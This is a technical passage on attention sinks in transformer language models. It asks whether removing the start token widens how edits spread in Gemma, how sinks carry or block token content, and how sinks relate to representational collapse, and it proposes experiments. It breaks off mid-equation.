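### Lost sink or damaged model?

The damage to Gemma may result from losing the sink. Without the sink, the words may mix too much, making their representations too similar and the predictions worse. The wide spread of the edit and the poor benchmark scores would then have the same cause, and the experiment would largely support Barbero and colleagues' interpretation.

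Removing bos might also produce both results by damaging the model. Heads that relied on bos for no-ops add a mixture of ordinary value vectors instead, so the layers above receive input unlike anything in training. Those layers might then respond erratically and magnify any small difference, regardless of where the attention goes. In the theorem's terms, this damage would increase the amplification per layer, whereas the sink explanation is that the path weights grow. The heat maps can't distinguish the two explanations, because both would make the later tokens change more.

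A missing start token can hurt a model's performance even without attention sinks. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) describes a recurrent language model, which carries a running summary of the text forward and has no softmax attention over earlier tokens. Some versions, especially small ones, did significantly worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, when the special token at the start was missing. Two copies of the token in a row worked even better than one, although the training data never contained two in a row. Gemma may also depend on its start token for reasons unrelated to where attention goes.

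### Models in which the two come apart

Some other models let us distinguish between the explanations, because removing bos affects their sinks and their predictions differently. Peng and colleagues measured both on passages of up to 64 tokens. In Mistral 7B v0.3, removing bos reduced the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 from 87.45% to 1.87%, yet the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, most of the sink remained, and the loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79.

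The result for Mistral also holds on passages from Wikipedia. Using the same threshold, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) found in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* that Mistral's sink rate was 98% with bos and 3% without it. Llama 2 7B's rate was 93% either way.

Repeating the Shakespeare experiment on these models would be cheap, and the two explanations predict different results:

| Model, with bos removed | Sink rate | Loss | If lost sinks widen the spread | If damage widens the spread |
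|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87% to 2% | 2.44 to 2.39 | Much wider | About the same |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 94% to 89% | 2.66 to 2.79 | Slightly wider | Somewhat wider |
| 120M model, bos not fixed | 83% to 50% | 2.67 to 2.68 | Wider | About the same |

Mistral is the most informative case because it predicts text as well without bos as with it. If the edit spread much further in Mistral without bos, damage to the model would be an unlikely reason. LLaMA 3.1 8B is less informative because its sink and its predictions both change only a little.

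The test on Mistral is weak because the sink rate covers only the first position, and attention that leaves it could collect on another token, such as a full stop. Peng and colleagues suspect that Mistral has other ways of switching heads off. Anyone running the test would need to check how much attention the ordinary words gained. Short passages may also fail to show harm that appears only in longer ones, where there are more tokens to mix.

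### Weakening the sink inside the network

Comparing different models doesn't isolate the sink's effect, because the models may differ in other ways. A better experiment would use a single model, keep the full input, including bos, and weaken only the sink. Blocking all attention to bos wouldn't work, because attention in Gemma depends on the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions. If no word could attend to bos in any layer, every word would get exactly the representation it would have had without bos, and the experiment would reproduce the original one along with its confound.

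Several teams have weakened or moved sinks with gentler methods, mostly to learn how they form. In GPT-2, each query includes a learned constant called a bias. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that setting this bias to zero in every layer substantially weakens the sink. Erasing the first token's embedding leaves the sink intact, with an average attention of 0.56 on the first position. In LLaMA3 8B, removing the output of a feed-forward block suppresses the sink. Either way of weakening the sink could be combined with an edit to the prompt.

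The method in *BOS Summary* (2026) keeps the prompt the same but changes the query of the bos token at one layer, which weakens the sink in all later layers and sends the freed attention to the prompt. The altered bos token then contains information about the particular prompt, so an edit to the prompt could reach every later token through bos itself. A wider spread would therefore not show the effect of a weaker sink alone.

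Any such intervention also needs a control, because altering a network's internals can itself do damage. Yang and Song (2026) give a useful example in *Before Attention Sinks Form*. They changed the singular values of the matrix of all token representations after one layer. These values measure how strongly the representations vary along different directions. That layer had already computed its attention, so any effect on sinks had to appear in later layers. For comparison, they made random changes to the singular values that moved the matrix by the same distance. Relative to these controls, sink strength in later layers fell by 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1, and rose by 0.056 in GPT-OSS. These shifts are probably too small to visibly affect how an edit spreads, but using random controls is clearly better than comparing an altered model with an intact one.

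Interventions of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a model that handles sound and video as well as text. Disabling a few coordinates of the sink token's representation reduced the scores on all four tasks of a benchmark to zero, while disabling the same coordinates at a different token left the scores close to normal, between 53 and 80. A control for the Gemma question therefore has to match the damage to the predictions as well as the size of the intervention.

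### A cleaner test

A simple way to weaken the sink gradually is to subtract a number $\beta$ from the score that each word gives to bos, in every head. The sink's new weight is given by the same formula as an edited word's new weight after its score rises by $\Delta$, with $-\beta$ in place of $\Delta$. Within a head, all the other weights grow by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. In later layers the proportions can still shift, because the representations have changed by then. For a sink that starts with 0.8 of the attention, the effect is as follows.

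| $\beta$ | Weight of the sink | Weight left for the words | Growth in the words' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.7 times |

At $\beta = 0$ the model is intact, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches Gemma without bos. The published heat maps show the two ends of this scale, but intermediate values would be much more informative. If an edited word already affects later tokens far more than usual at $\beta = 1$, while the loss has hardly risen, then damage to the model would be a poor explanation for the larger effect. If instead the effect does not grow until the loss starts to rise, the original experiment probably recorded a model breaking down.

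The spread and the loss might also rise together. Interpreting the result would then require a control that damages the model without giving the words more attention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) separates where attention goes from what the token at that position delivers. One of its controls leaves the attention pattern alone and inserts an ordinary token's value vector at the position that receives the most attention. In Gemma, one could blend such a value into that of bos until the loss matched that of the model with the weakened sink. The value would have to come from an unrelated text so that it carried no trace of the edit. If the edit spread further with the weakened sink than with this equally harmful replacement, that would be good evidence that the sink itself limits the spread. The attention on bos would also need checking, because a foreign value in an early layer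 can alter the queries and keys in later ones.

For the measurement itself, it would be enough to record the relative change

$$r_j^{(\ell)} = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_j^{(\ell)} - x_j^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\lVert x_j^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

for each token $j$ after the edit and each layer $\ell$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the representation in the edited text. Taking the median over the later tokens gives one number per layer and prompt. A few hundred prompts would allow an estimate of the uncertainty, provided that each prompt counts as one observation, because the tokens of a single text influence one another. The edits should range from synonyms and typos to negations and changed names, and should come both early and late in the text.

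It would also be worth removing bos and then creating a new sink to see whether the spread narrows again. Kiya and colleagues created sinks by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. This raised the share of heads with a sink there from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, and from zero to 51% in Qwen2 7B. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports the same effect in Llama 3 after blocking a token in the middle of the text from attending to earlier ones. The artificial sink would have to come before the edited word, or at least be unable to attend to it.

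In Mistral, however, the method raised the share only from 4% to 15%. It may also fail in Gemma. Without bos, the first word already attends only to itself, and that isn't enough to make it a sink if Gemma behaves like the small models that were always trained with bos first.

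## Why does attention to the sink pass on so little, and what if the sink itself is changed?

When the sink is the first token, attention to it passes on almost nothing about a changed word because later words cannot alter the sink, its value vector is small, and its representation is nearly the same whichever word is there. This last property suggests that even replacing the first word of a prompt has little effect through the sink, although nobody seems to have measured this. Sinks later in a text may pass on more about a changed word because they can take in content from the words before them.

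### What an edit to a later word can't change

The first token attends only to itself, so editing a later word doesn't change its keys or values in any layer. The edit can still change how much attention the sink receives, but the sink's contribution to a head's output is always a multiple of the same vector. If that vector is short, a change in the sink's attention affects the output mainly through the weight that the other words gain or lose.

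### Small value vectors and the no-op

One attention head in Gemma 7B attends to a preceding apostrophe if there is one, and otherwise to the bos token. Barbero and colleagues compared the norms of the value vectors in one example and found that bos had the smallest and the apostrophe the largest. The head therefore adds a lot to a token that follows an apostrophe and very little to most other tokens. They call the default of attending to bos an "approximate no-op".

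That is one head in the first layer, but small sink values are common. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one in the same head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model tested, so the sink's value vector was roughly 3 to 20 times shorter (the paper gives 3 to 10).

To see how much a token really adds, one has to consider direction as well as length, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of token $j$ to the output $o_i$ of an attention block as

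$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, \alpha_{ij} v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix. The contributions from all heads and tokens sum to 1, and a negative one means that the token works against the output. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but contributed only 14.2% of the output. In the 1B model the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%. They list exactly the same numbers for the 3B model as for the 8B model, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

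A lemma in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* shows how short the sink's value has to be if a head is to add almost nothing. Suppose the sink has a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens can then cancel at most $\epsilon V$ of what the sink adds, so

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}}\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

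When $V = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a sink that receives 0.99 of the attention can have a value vector of length at most 0.06. If it receives 0.8, the limit rises to 0.31. A head with a moderately strong sink can therefore keep its output small either because the sink's value is close to zero or because it cancels part of what the other tokens add.

### Does the sink cancel other tokens?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks cancel part of what other tokens contribute. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another, while the sink's value vector had a similarity of about −0.2 with theirs. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* also found slightly negative similarities between the sink and the other tokens, and interprets the sink's contribution as a learned subtraction. Even when a head has no useful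 information to add, it gives small weights to many tokens. Because their value vectors partly agree, these small contributions add up in a common direction, and the sink's value vector counteracts them.

A small calculation shows how far this can go. Let ordinary values have length 1 and the sink's value length 0.2, with the similarities just given. The average of many ordinary values then has length $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, and mixing it with the sink's value gives these outputs:

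| Weight of the sink | Length of the output | Length if the sink's value were zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The output is shortest when the sink's weight is 0.75. This agrees with Cunningham and Muça Cirone, who measured that a head's output was shortest when the sink had clearly less than all the attention. But once the weight exceeds two thirds, the sink makes the output longer than a zero vector in its place would. The sink mainly removes the common direction, which is the part of the output that lies along the average of the ordinary values. At a weight of 0.75, it cancels 60% of that part.

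In a test on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, a measure of prediction error) rose steadily as the sink's value was shrunk towards zero in layers 2 to 30. The model therefore uses the sink's value, but the test doesn't show that the value matters because it opposes the ordinary tokens. The test altered more than 900 heads at once, and later layers may depend on the constant vector that these heads normally add. A better test would remove only the part of the sink's value that opposes the ordinary tokens, and compare this with removing an equally long part in some other direction.

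In image models, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found less dependence on the sink's exact value. Setting the value of a no-op-like sink to zero, or replacing it with another sink's value, barely changed the model's final representations, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value was disruptive. It's hard to say whether the difference comes from the models or from the measure, since perplexity may reflect effects that a comparison of representations misses.

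The dispute has limited bearing on how an edit spreads. If a head subtracts the same constant vector in the original and the edited text, the difference between the two outputs is unchanged. With fixed attention weights, a changed word $i$ moves the output by $\alpha_{ji}\,dv_i$, whatever the sink's value is. So cancelling the drift may improve the model's predictions, but the small weight left for the changed word still limits the spread.

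If the edit also draws attention away from the sink, the sink's opposing value makes the output change slightly more. Each unit of weight that moves from the sink to a word changes the output by $v_i - v_{\text{sink}}$, which has length 1.06 with the lengths and similarities above, compared with 1 for a sink whose value is zero.

### How the first token becomes nearly constant

A bos token is the same in every prompt, so its representation can't vary. In a model without one, the first word of the text becomes the sink, but that word's meaning mostly doesn't affect the heads that attend to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They studied Llama and Qwen models and described the process in most detail for Llama 2 7B.

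The process starts in an early feed-forward block, which adds extremely large values to a few coordinates of the first token's representation. These are massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, they arise in the feed-forward block of the second layer. For each affected coordinate $k$, the output of that block is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the token's normalised vector, $d$ the number of coordinates, $s$ a fixed direction of length 1, and $\theta$ the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s$. Because of the square, a token with a cosine of 0.9 gets 81 times as large an output as one with a cosine of 0.1. Most tokens are nowhere near the direction $s$. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

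The first token ends up close to $s$ because it attends only to itself. The early attention blocks apply the same fixed matrices to it in every prompt, and training can shape these matrices so that they turn almost any word towards $s$. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* identifies a related advantage, that the first token's value vector goes through undiluted. A later token receives an average of several value vectors, which evens out their differences. For example, the average of four unrelated vectors of length 1 has length 0.5.

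Sun and colleagues tested how general this is by putting each token in a model's vocabulary in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there. Across seven models, between 98.4% and 99.93% of tokens did so, though the same tokens rarely developed massive activations at later positions. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

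Next, normalisation removes most of what distinguishes one first word from another, because it gives every token's vector the same length:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, of which two are 1,000 and the rest are about 1 in size. Its length is about 1,416, and normalisation reduces this to $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ by multiplying every coordinate by about 0.045. Without the two large coordinates, the length would already be about 64 and the others would keep their size, so the presence of the large coordinates shrinks the others by a factor of about 22. If two first words had the same large coordinates but were otherwise unrelated, their vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.998.

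Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the representations of tokens with massive activations differed before the feed-forward block that creates those activations, but had similarities close to 1 after it. Keys and values are computed from the normalised vector, so they hardly vary either. In effect, the sink works like a fixed parameter of the model, located at a token's position.

The first word's content is still in the residual stream, and it becomes readable again if a later block cancels the massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, a feed-forward block near the end does this. Of the model's 32 attention blocks, two come before the massive activations appear, 29 run while they are present, and one comes after they are cancelled. In Qwen3 14B, the corresponding numbers are 7, 33 and 0. So heads in a few layers can read the first word like any other.

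Not every model with sinks makes the first token constant in this way. Sun and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave any one position in the first half of the text more than 30% of its attention on average. In their standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46.0% of heads had a sink. A version that normalised differently reduced the largest activation to 92, and 42.0% of heads still had a sink. Another version replaced normalisation with a function that limits each coordinate separately. Its largest activation was 153, and 61.0% of heads had a sink. Both versions predicted text about as well as the standard design. In such models, large coordinates can't make the word's content negligible, so one would have to measure directly how much of that content the sink passes on.

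### Changing the first word of a prompt

In a chat, the user often can't edit the sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the first three tokens were sinks in DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model based on Qwen. These were the bos token and two tokens of the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking.

But suppose a model without a bos token reads "The river bank was closed", and we replace "The" with "A". Going by the path weights in Barbero and colleagues' theorem, this could have a large effect on later words. Near-constancy suggests a much smaller effect, and the figures above give a rough estimate of it.

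Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1. Normalisation leaves the first word's own content at 0.045 of its usual strength, so two unrelated first words give the sink values that differ by about $0.045 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.064$. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the sink, swapping one first word for the other changes the head's output by 0.8 × 0.064 = 0.05. Replacing an ordinary word that gets 0.05 of the attention with an unrelated word changes the output by $0.05 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.07$. The first word gets 16 times as much attention but has a slightly smaller effect. If the massive activations were ten times larger, its effect would be about ten times smaller.

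This is an inference from how the sink forms, and it applies only to the layers with massive activations. In the first seven layers of Qwen3 14B, the first word can affect its neighbours like any other word, and they can pass the change on. If the prompt begins with "Never" instead of "Always", the difference will probably reach the later words this way. In the layers above, many heads attend to the sink, but the change is unlikely to spread further through them because the sink is nearly constant there.

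GPT-2 provides some indirect support, because its sink survives when the first word's embedding is erased. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports that average attention on the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.017 when that position was given the second position's encoding vector. The sink in GPT-2 thus depends on the token's position and hardly at all on which word it is. But these figures measure the attention the sink receives, so they wouldn't show a change in what it passes on.

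An easy, direct test would be to replace the first word of a few hundred texts, run them through a model without a bos token, and record how much the later representations change. A second run would use the same edited texts but restore the original first word's keys and values in every layer that has massive activations. If the later representations change just as much as in the first run, the change reached them by other routes and the sink passed on very little.

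Two kinds of edit could have a much larger effect, though this is again an inference. The first is putting one of the rare vocabulary items that don't develop massive activations in first position there. Qwen2.5 7B has about 2,500 of these among its 152,064 vocabulary items, and with one of them in first position, the model might lose its usual sink or form one elsewhere. The second is inserting a word at the beginning. The inserted word would take over as the sink, and the old first word would move to second position, where it would normally have no massive activations. The old word's representation would therefore change drastically, even though the word is the same.

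### Altering the sink from inside

Changing the sink's internal vectors can do far more harm than replacing the token with a different word, because it may destroy the features that make the token a sink. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports that, in a model for sound, video and text, setting a single coordinate of the sink's keys to zero substantially reduced attention to the sink.

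Even the rounding caused by quantisation, which stores keys and values with fewer bits to save memory, can be a problem. Su and colleagues cite a study, KVSink, which found that sinks are highly sensitive to quantisation because their values are so small. If stored numbers are multiples of 0.1, the rounding error can be as large as 0.05, which is 5% of a coordinate of size 1 but half of a coordinate of size 0.1. The sink's error also affects other tokens more than an ordinary token's error does, because almost all of them give the sink a large attention weight.

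Some researchers change the sink to give the model extra information. *BOS Summary* mentions SinkTrack, which inserts features of the context into the sink. It also describes OutRo, which lets sink tokens attend to the rest of the input and adjusts head outputs. Letting sink tokens attend to more of the input brought only marginal gains on its own. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports consistent gains from inserting information into sink tokens, although the sink's own head outputs remained almost identical, with minimal differences in the last layer.

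These results are compatible with a sink that passes on a little of its content. They don't measure how much, because a benchmark score can improve even when the representations move only slightly. They also all come from inserting new content inside the network, which may bypass the early layers where an ordinary word's content would fade.

### Sinks at later positions

A full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so it could pick up an edit and pass it on to every token that attends to the full stop. Sun and colleagues found that this largely doesn't happen with delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. In early layers, their normalised vectors are unusually large, and many heads at these positions attend mostly to the token itself, whatever the context. The delimiters are therefore isolated in much the same way as the first token, and the same feed-forward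 block then gives them massive activations.

The isolation is only approximate. Suppose a full stop gives 0.9 of its attention to itself in the early layers and the other 0.1 to earlier words. Once it has massive activations, normalisation weakens the content from those words to 0.045 of its usual strength. Later heads would read it at about 0.1 × 0.045 = 0.0045 of full strength. With these figures, the full stop would insulate almost as well as the first token. But some heads may attend much more to earlier words, and only normalisation weakens any content they add before the massive activations form.

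Other sinks, which Wong and colleagues call secondary sinks, form much later. They fed texts from mathematical reasoning to 11 model families and looked for tokens whose representation had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the first token. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 behaved normally until the feed-forward block of layer 22 turned their vectors towards the first token's direction and made them very long. They remained sinks for 2 to 22 layers.

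By layer 22, such a token has been collecting information from earlier words for almost half the network. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) likewise reports that later sinks often gather context from preceding tokens, so they can't always serve purely as dumps for attention. Near-constancy should hide much of this content while the token is a sink, but a similarity of 0.95 is a fairly loose criterion. It allows up to 31% of the vector's length to lie in other directions, compared with about 6% at a similarity of 0.998. The actual similarities may be higher than the threshold, and the secondary sinks also have small values. Still, they hold more information than the first token does, and there is less assurance that they won't pass it on.

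An edit might also determine whether a later token becomes a sink at all. Wong and colleagues found that future secondary sinks already formed a separate cluster from similar tokens by layer 19. Replacing a future sink's vectors in earlier layers with those of an average token often prevented the sink from forming, and this worked more often at later layers. The layers that determine whether a token becomes a sink combine information from the preceding text, so changing a word there could create or remove a later sink and redirect the attention of many tokens at once. Wong and colleagues didn't edit any prompts, so it's unknown how often this happens.

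The effect would also depend strongly on the model. The Llama 3.1 models had no secondary sinks, while in 30 reasoning texts Qwen2.5 14B had 87 and Qwen3 32B had 33,727, over a thousand per text. Wong and colleagues describe these tokens as uninformative, and many are line breaks. But in Qwen3 14B, 13.9% of them were the digit "1", and a digit can matter a great deal in a mathematical argument.

### Sinks as tags

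Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that later sinks pass on something useful. They describe a sink that "catches" the attention of a group of tokens, "tags" them by adding the same vector to each, and "releases" them into the residual stream, where later layers can use the tag to identify the group.

Their evidence comes from Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. In one head of layer 3, a prompt produced two sinks, and the head's outputs fell into two clusters depending on which sink each token attended to. Similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. This shows that the mark lasts but not that the model uses it, since later layers might ignore the difference or separate the same tokens for another reason.

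They also constructed a two-layer model that takes a row of numbers with one separator and outputs the average of the numbers after the separator. In the first layer, the separator acts as a sink for itself and everything that follows, and adds a large value to a coordinate that tags the numbers after it. In the second layer, the last token attends evenly to only the tagged numbers. They claim in the abstract that such tasks "necessitate" this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that it is sufficient for this task, by giving parameters with which it works. Other solutions may exist.

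A tagging sink passes on the location of a boundary to later tokens, but not the content of the tokens before it. In the example, the answer for the input 2, 4, separator, 6, 10 is 8. Changing the 2 to 20 has no effect, because the separator's tag contains nothing about the numbers before it. Moving the separator one place to the left changes the answer to 6.67, because the 4 now carries a tag too. An edit that adds or removes a boundary could therefore affect every token after it.

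To test whether real models depend on tags, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of Phi-3 Medium, each with half its weights removed by a different method. OATS preserves the simple matrix structure that creates sinks, while Wanda and SparseGPT removed some sinks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three versions performed similarly without worked examples in the prompt. With up to five examples, the OATS version scored highest, and the SparseGPT version didn't improve. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart, but OATS may also preserve other things that matter for learning from examples, so the evidence for tags is weak.

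Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op account describes the sink at the first token, while their tagging account describes the sinks that appear later and depend on the text. The two are compatible, because a bos token comes before every boundary in the text and can't mark any of them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's account comes closer to contradicting the no-op account, because both concern the first token. If "no-op" means that the sink's value could just as well be zero, their experiment contradicts it for LLaMA 3.1 8B. If it means that the head adds only a small, fixed vector, the two accounts differ only on what that vector is for.

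A single model can contain different kinds of sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found two groups in DINOv2, an image model. Sinks in the first group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The second group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to many tokens, as a tagging sink would. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models and calls sinks with large value vectors "computationally active".

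A sink's value vector doesn't spread an edit if it stays the same when the text changes, even if the vector is large. To find the sinks that spread edits, one could run a language model on the original and edited texts and multiply each sink's attention weight by the change in its value vector. This product is exactly zero for a first token that comes before the edit, but for a line break a thousand tokens later, it would show how much of the edit the sink passes on.

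## Do sinks form in order to stop tokens from mixing too much?

Sinks probably help to keep tokens' representations distinct, but nobody has shown that they form for that reason. Barbero and colleagues predicted that sinks would be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and found both effects. Sun and colleagues later raised the share of attention heads with sinks from 4% to 46% by changing only the size of the heads, and in their larger models the maximum text length made little difference. Neither team measured how alike the tokens became in the models it trained, so the link between mixing and sink formation is still an inference.

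### Why a model might need to limit mixing

Attention computes averages, and repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose three tokens are represented by the numbers 10, 16 and 22. In each layer, every token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, and the average replaces its number. After one layer the numbers are 10, 13 and 16, and after two they are 10, 11.5 and 13. The gaps halve in every layer. After ten layers all three numbers lie within about 0.01 of each other, and the tokens would be hard to distinguish in later layers.

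*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares too much mixing between tokens to stirring paints until only one colour is left. In a model made only of attention layers, this collapse is certain if there is one token that all the others can attend to, directly or through intermediate tokens. Sparse attention slows the collapse but can't prevent it.

A sink is such a token, so in this kind of model it makes the mixing worse. If the second and third tokens each gave 0.8 of their attention to the first, the numbers would be 10, 11.2 and 11.8 after a single layer. A sink can protect the other tokens only if its value vector is small and the model has a residual stream, because then a token that attends mostly to the sink receives almost nothing and keeps what it had.

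With a residual stream, the average is added to the old number instead of replacing it, so the three numbers become 20, 29 and 38. Layer normalisation would undo this growth, so the gaps matter only relative to the size of the numbers. The gap between neighbours falls from 60% of the first number to 45%, a factor of 0.75 per layer. After 32 layers, 0.01% of the original relative gap remains. If a sink with a value of zero is placed in front of the three tokens and takes 0.8 of their attention, the factor becomes 0.92, and 6% of the relative gap remains after 32 layers.

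Real models lose much less than this, because their value matrices and feed-forward blocks can separate tokens again. Lee points out that some mixing is desirable, since tokens have to share information. The argument requires only that, without sinks, heads would mix tokens more than is useful.

### Two kinds of collapse

Barbero and colleagues distinguish two ways in which representations can become too similar. The first is rank collapse. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the representations after the last layer and $\bar x$ their average. Rank collapse at level $\Delta$ means that

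$$\mu(X) = \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \bar x \rVert^2 \Big)^{1/2} < \Delta ,$$

so all the tokens lie close to the average. The name is slightly misleading, as Barbero and colleagues acknowledge, because the matrix of representations can keep its full rank however small $\Delta$ is.

The second is representational collapse, which comes from Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!* It concerns texts that end with the same token twice, and it means that

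$$\lVert x_n - x_{n-1} \rVert < \Delta$$

once the text before the repeated token is long enough. Because of the causal mask, $x_{n-1}$ is the vector from which the model would have predicted the next token if the text had ended one token earlier. If the two vectors are nearly equal, the model can't respond differently to, say, 200 ones and 201 ones. The 2024 paper links this to errors in counting and copying.

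Rank collapse implies representational collapse. Proposition 3.1 states that if $\mu(X) < \Delta/2$, then $\lVert x_n - x_{n-1}\rVert < \Delta$. The proof goes through the average:

$$\lVert x_n - x_{n-1} \rVert \le \lVert x_n - \bar x \rVert + \lVert x_{n-1} - \bar x \rVert \le 2\mu(X) < \Delta .$$

The first step is the triangle inequality, and the second holds because no token can be further from the average than $\mu(X)$. We can tighten this bound slightly because the sum in $\mu(X)$ includes the squares of both distances. The two distances therefore add up to at most $\sqrt{2}\,\mu(X)$, and it is enough that $\mu(X)$ is below $0.71\,\Delta$.

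The converse is false. If three tokens have the representations 0, 10 and 10, the last two have collapsed completely, but $\mu(X)$ is about 8.2.

Barbero and colleagues associate rank collapse with depth and representational collapse with the length of the text. They also say that rank collapse only really occurs in linear systems, and real transformers are nonlinear. So the question for trained models is how similar the token representations become and whether that does harm.

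### Ever longer sums in Gemma 7B

To measure this, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B addition prompts of increasing length, such as "Could you add these numbers 10+06+03+10+08", and computed $\mu(X)$ at the final layer with and without the bos token. The representations were considerably more spread out with bos, and the difference grew with prompt length.

The growing difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because $\mu(X)$ increases with the number of tokens even when their typical distance from the average stays the same. Suppose a typical token is 2 units from the average with bos and 1 unit without it. With 16 tokens, $\mu(X)$ is 8 with bos and 4 without it. With 64 tokens, it is 16 and 8. The difference has doubled, although the typical distances haven't changed. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ would remove this effect.

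The measure also depends on the length of the vectors, which was also a problem in the Shakespeare experiment. Barbero and colleagues plotted the lengths and found a wider distribution with bos, which they present as a further sign of dispersion. Average cosine similarity would have been a better measure because it ignores length.

Gemma without bos is also a damaged model, so its representations may be similar for reasons other than its missing sink.

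### Is low sensitivity good or bad?

A model with over-squashing is not sensitive enough to some tokens. Lee defines over-squashing using the Jacobian, so that the more sensitive one token remains to another, the less over-squashing there is between them. Barbero and colleagues use the same Jacobian to measure mixing, and they consider it a benefit that a sink reduces this sensitivity. They also suggest that their experiment with the changed word could measure over-squashing. By Lee's definition, Gemma would have more over-squashing with its sink than without it.

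Both views can be right if the sink lowers sensitivity selectively. This requires, among other things, that a token keeps its own content while taking in less from others. In the earlier example with five tokens and two layers, the sink reduced the combined path weight from tokens 2 to 4 to token 5 from 1.70 to 0.34. The path weight from token 5 to itself fell much less, from 1.44 to 1.10, because most of it comes from the residual stream. Token 5's own share among the four ordinary tokens therefore rose from 46% to 76%. This helps counter representational collapse, which happens when the content of all the earlier tokens far outweighs that of the last token.

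The last token has to keep its own content, but it also has to predict what comes next, which often depends on a particular earlier word. So the second requirement is that some heads still attend strongly to the relevant words.

| | Total weight on the relevant word | Total weight on each irrelevant word |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 heads attend evenly | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 28 heads give 0.95 to the sink, 4 heads give 0.9 to the relevant word | 3.6 | 0.02 |

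In the second case, the model is about 11 times more sensitive to the relevant word and about 18 times less sensitive to each irrelevant one. It mixes tokens less and also has less over-squashing where over-squashing would do harm.

To find out whether real models work like this, one would have to measure their sensitivity to relevant and irrelevant words separately, and check whether a stronger sink increases the ratio of the first to the second. A test with a single synonym isn't enough, because a good model should mostly ignore a change from "greatest" to "best" anyway. If a sink lowered the sensitivity to every word by the same factor, it would be hard to call it a defence against over-squashing.

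### When does denser attention make tokens more alike?

The argument so far assumes that tokens become more similar if heads spread their attention widely. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether this is true depends on what the head does with the vectors it collects.

They consider one head and one attention step. Let $Z$ be the matrix of normalised token vectors, with one column $Z_i$ per token, and let $\beta Z$ be the same vectors at the length they have in the residual stream. The matrix $W$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The tokens after the step are

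$$Y(\lambda) = \beta Z + W Z \big( (1-\lambda) I + \lambda A_u \big)^{\top},$$

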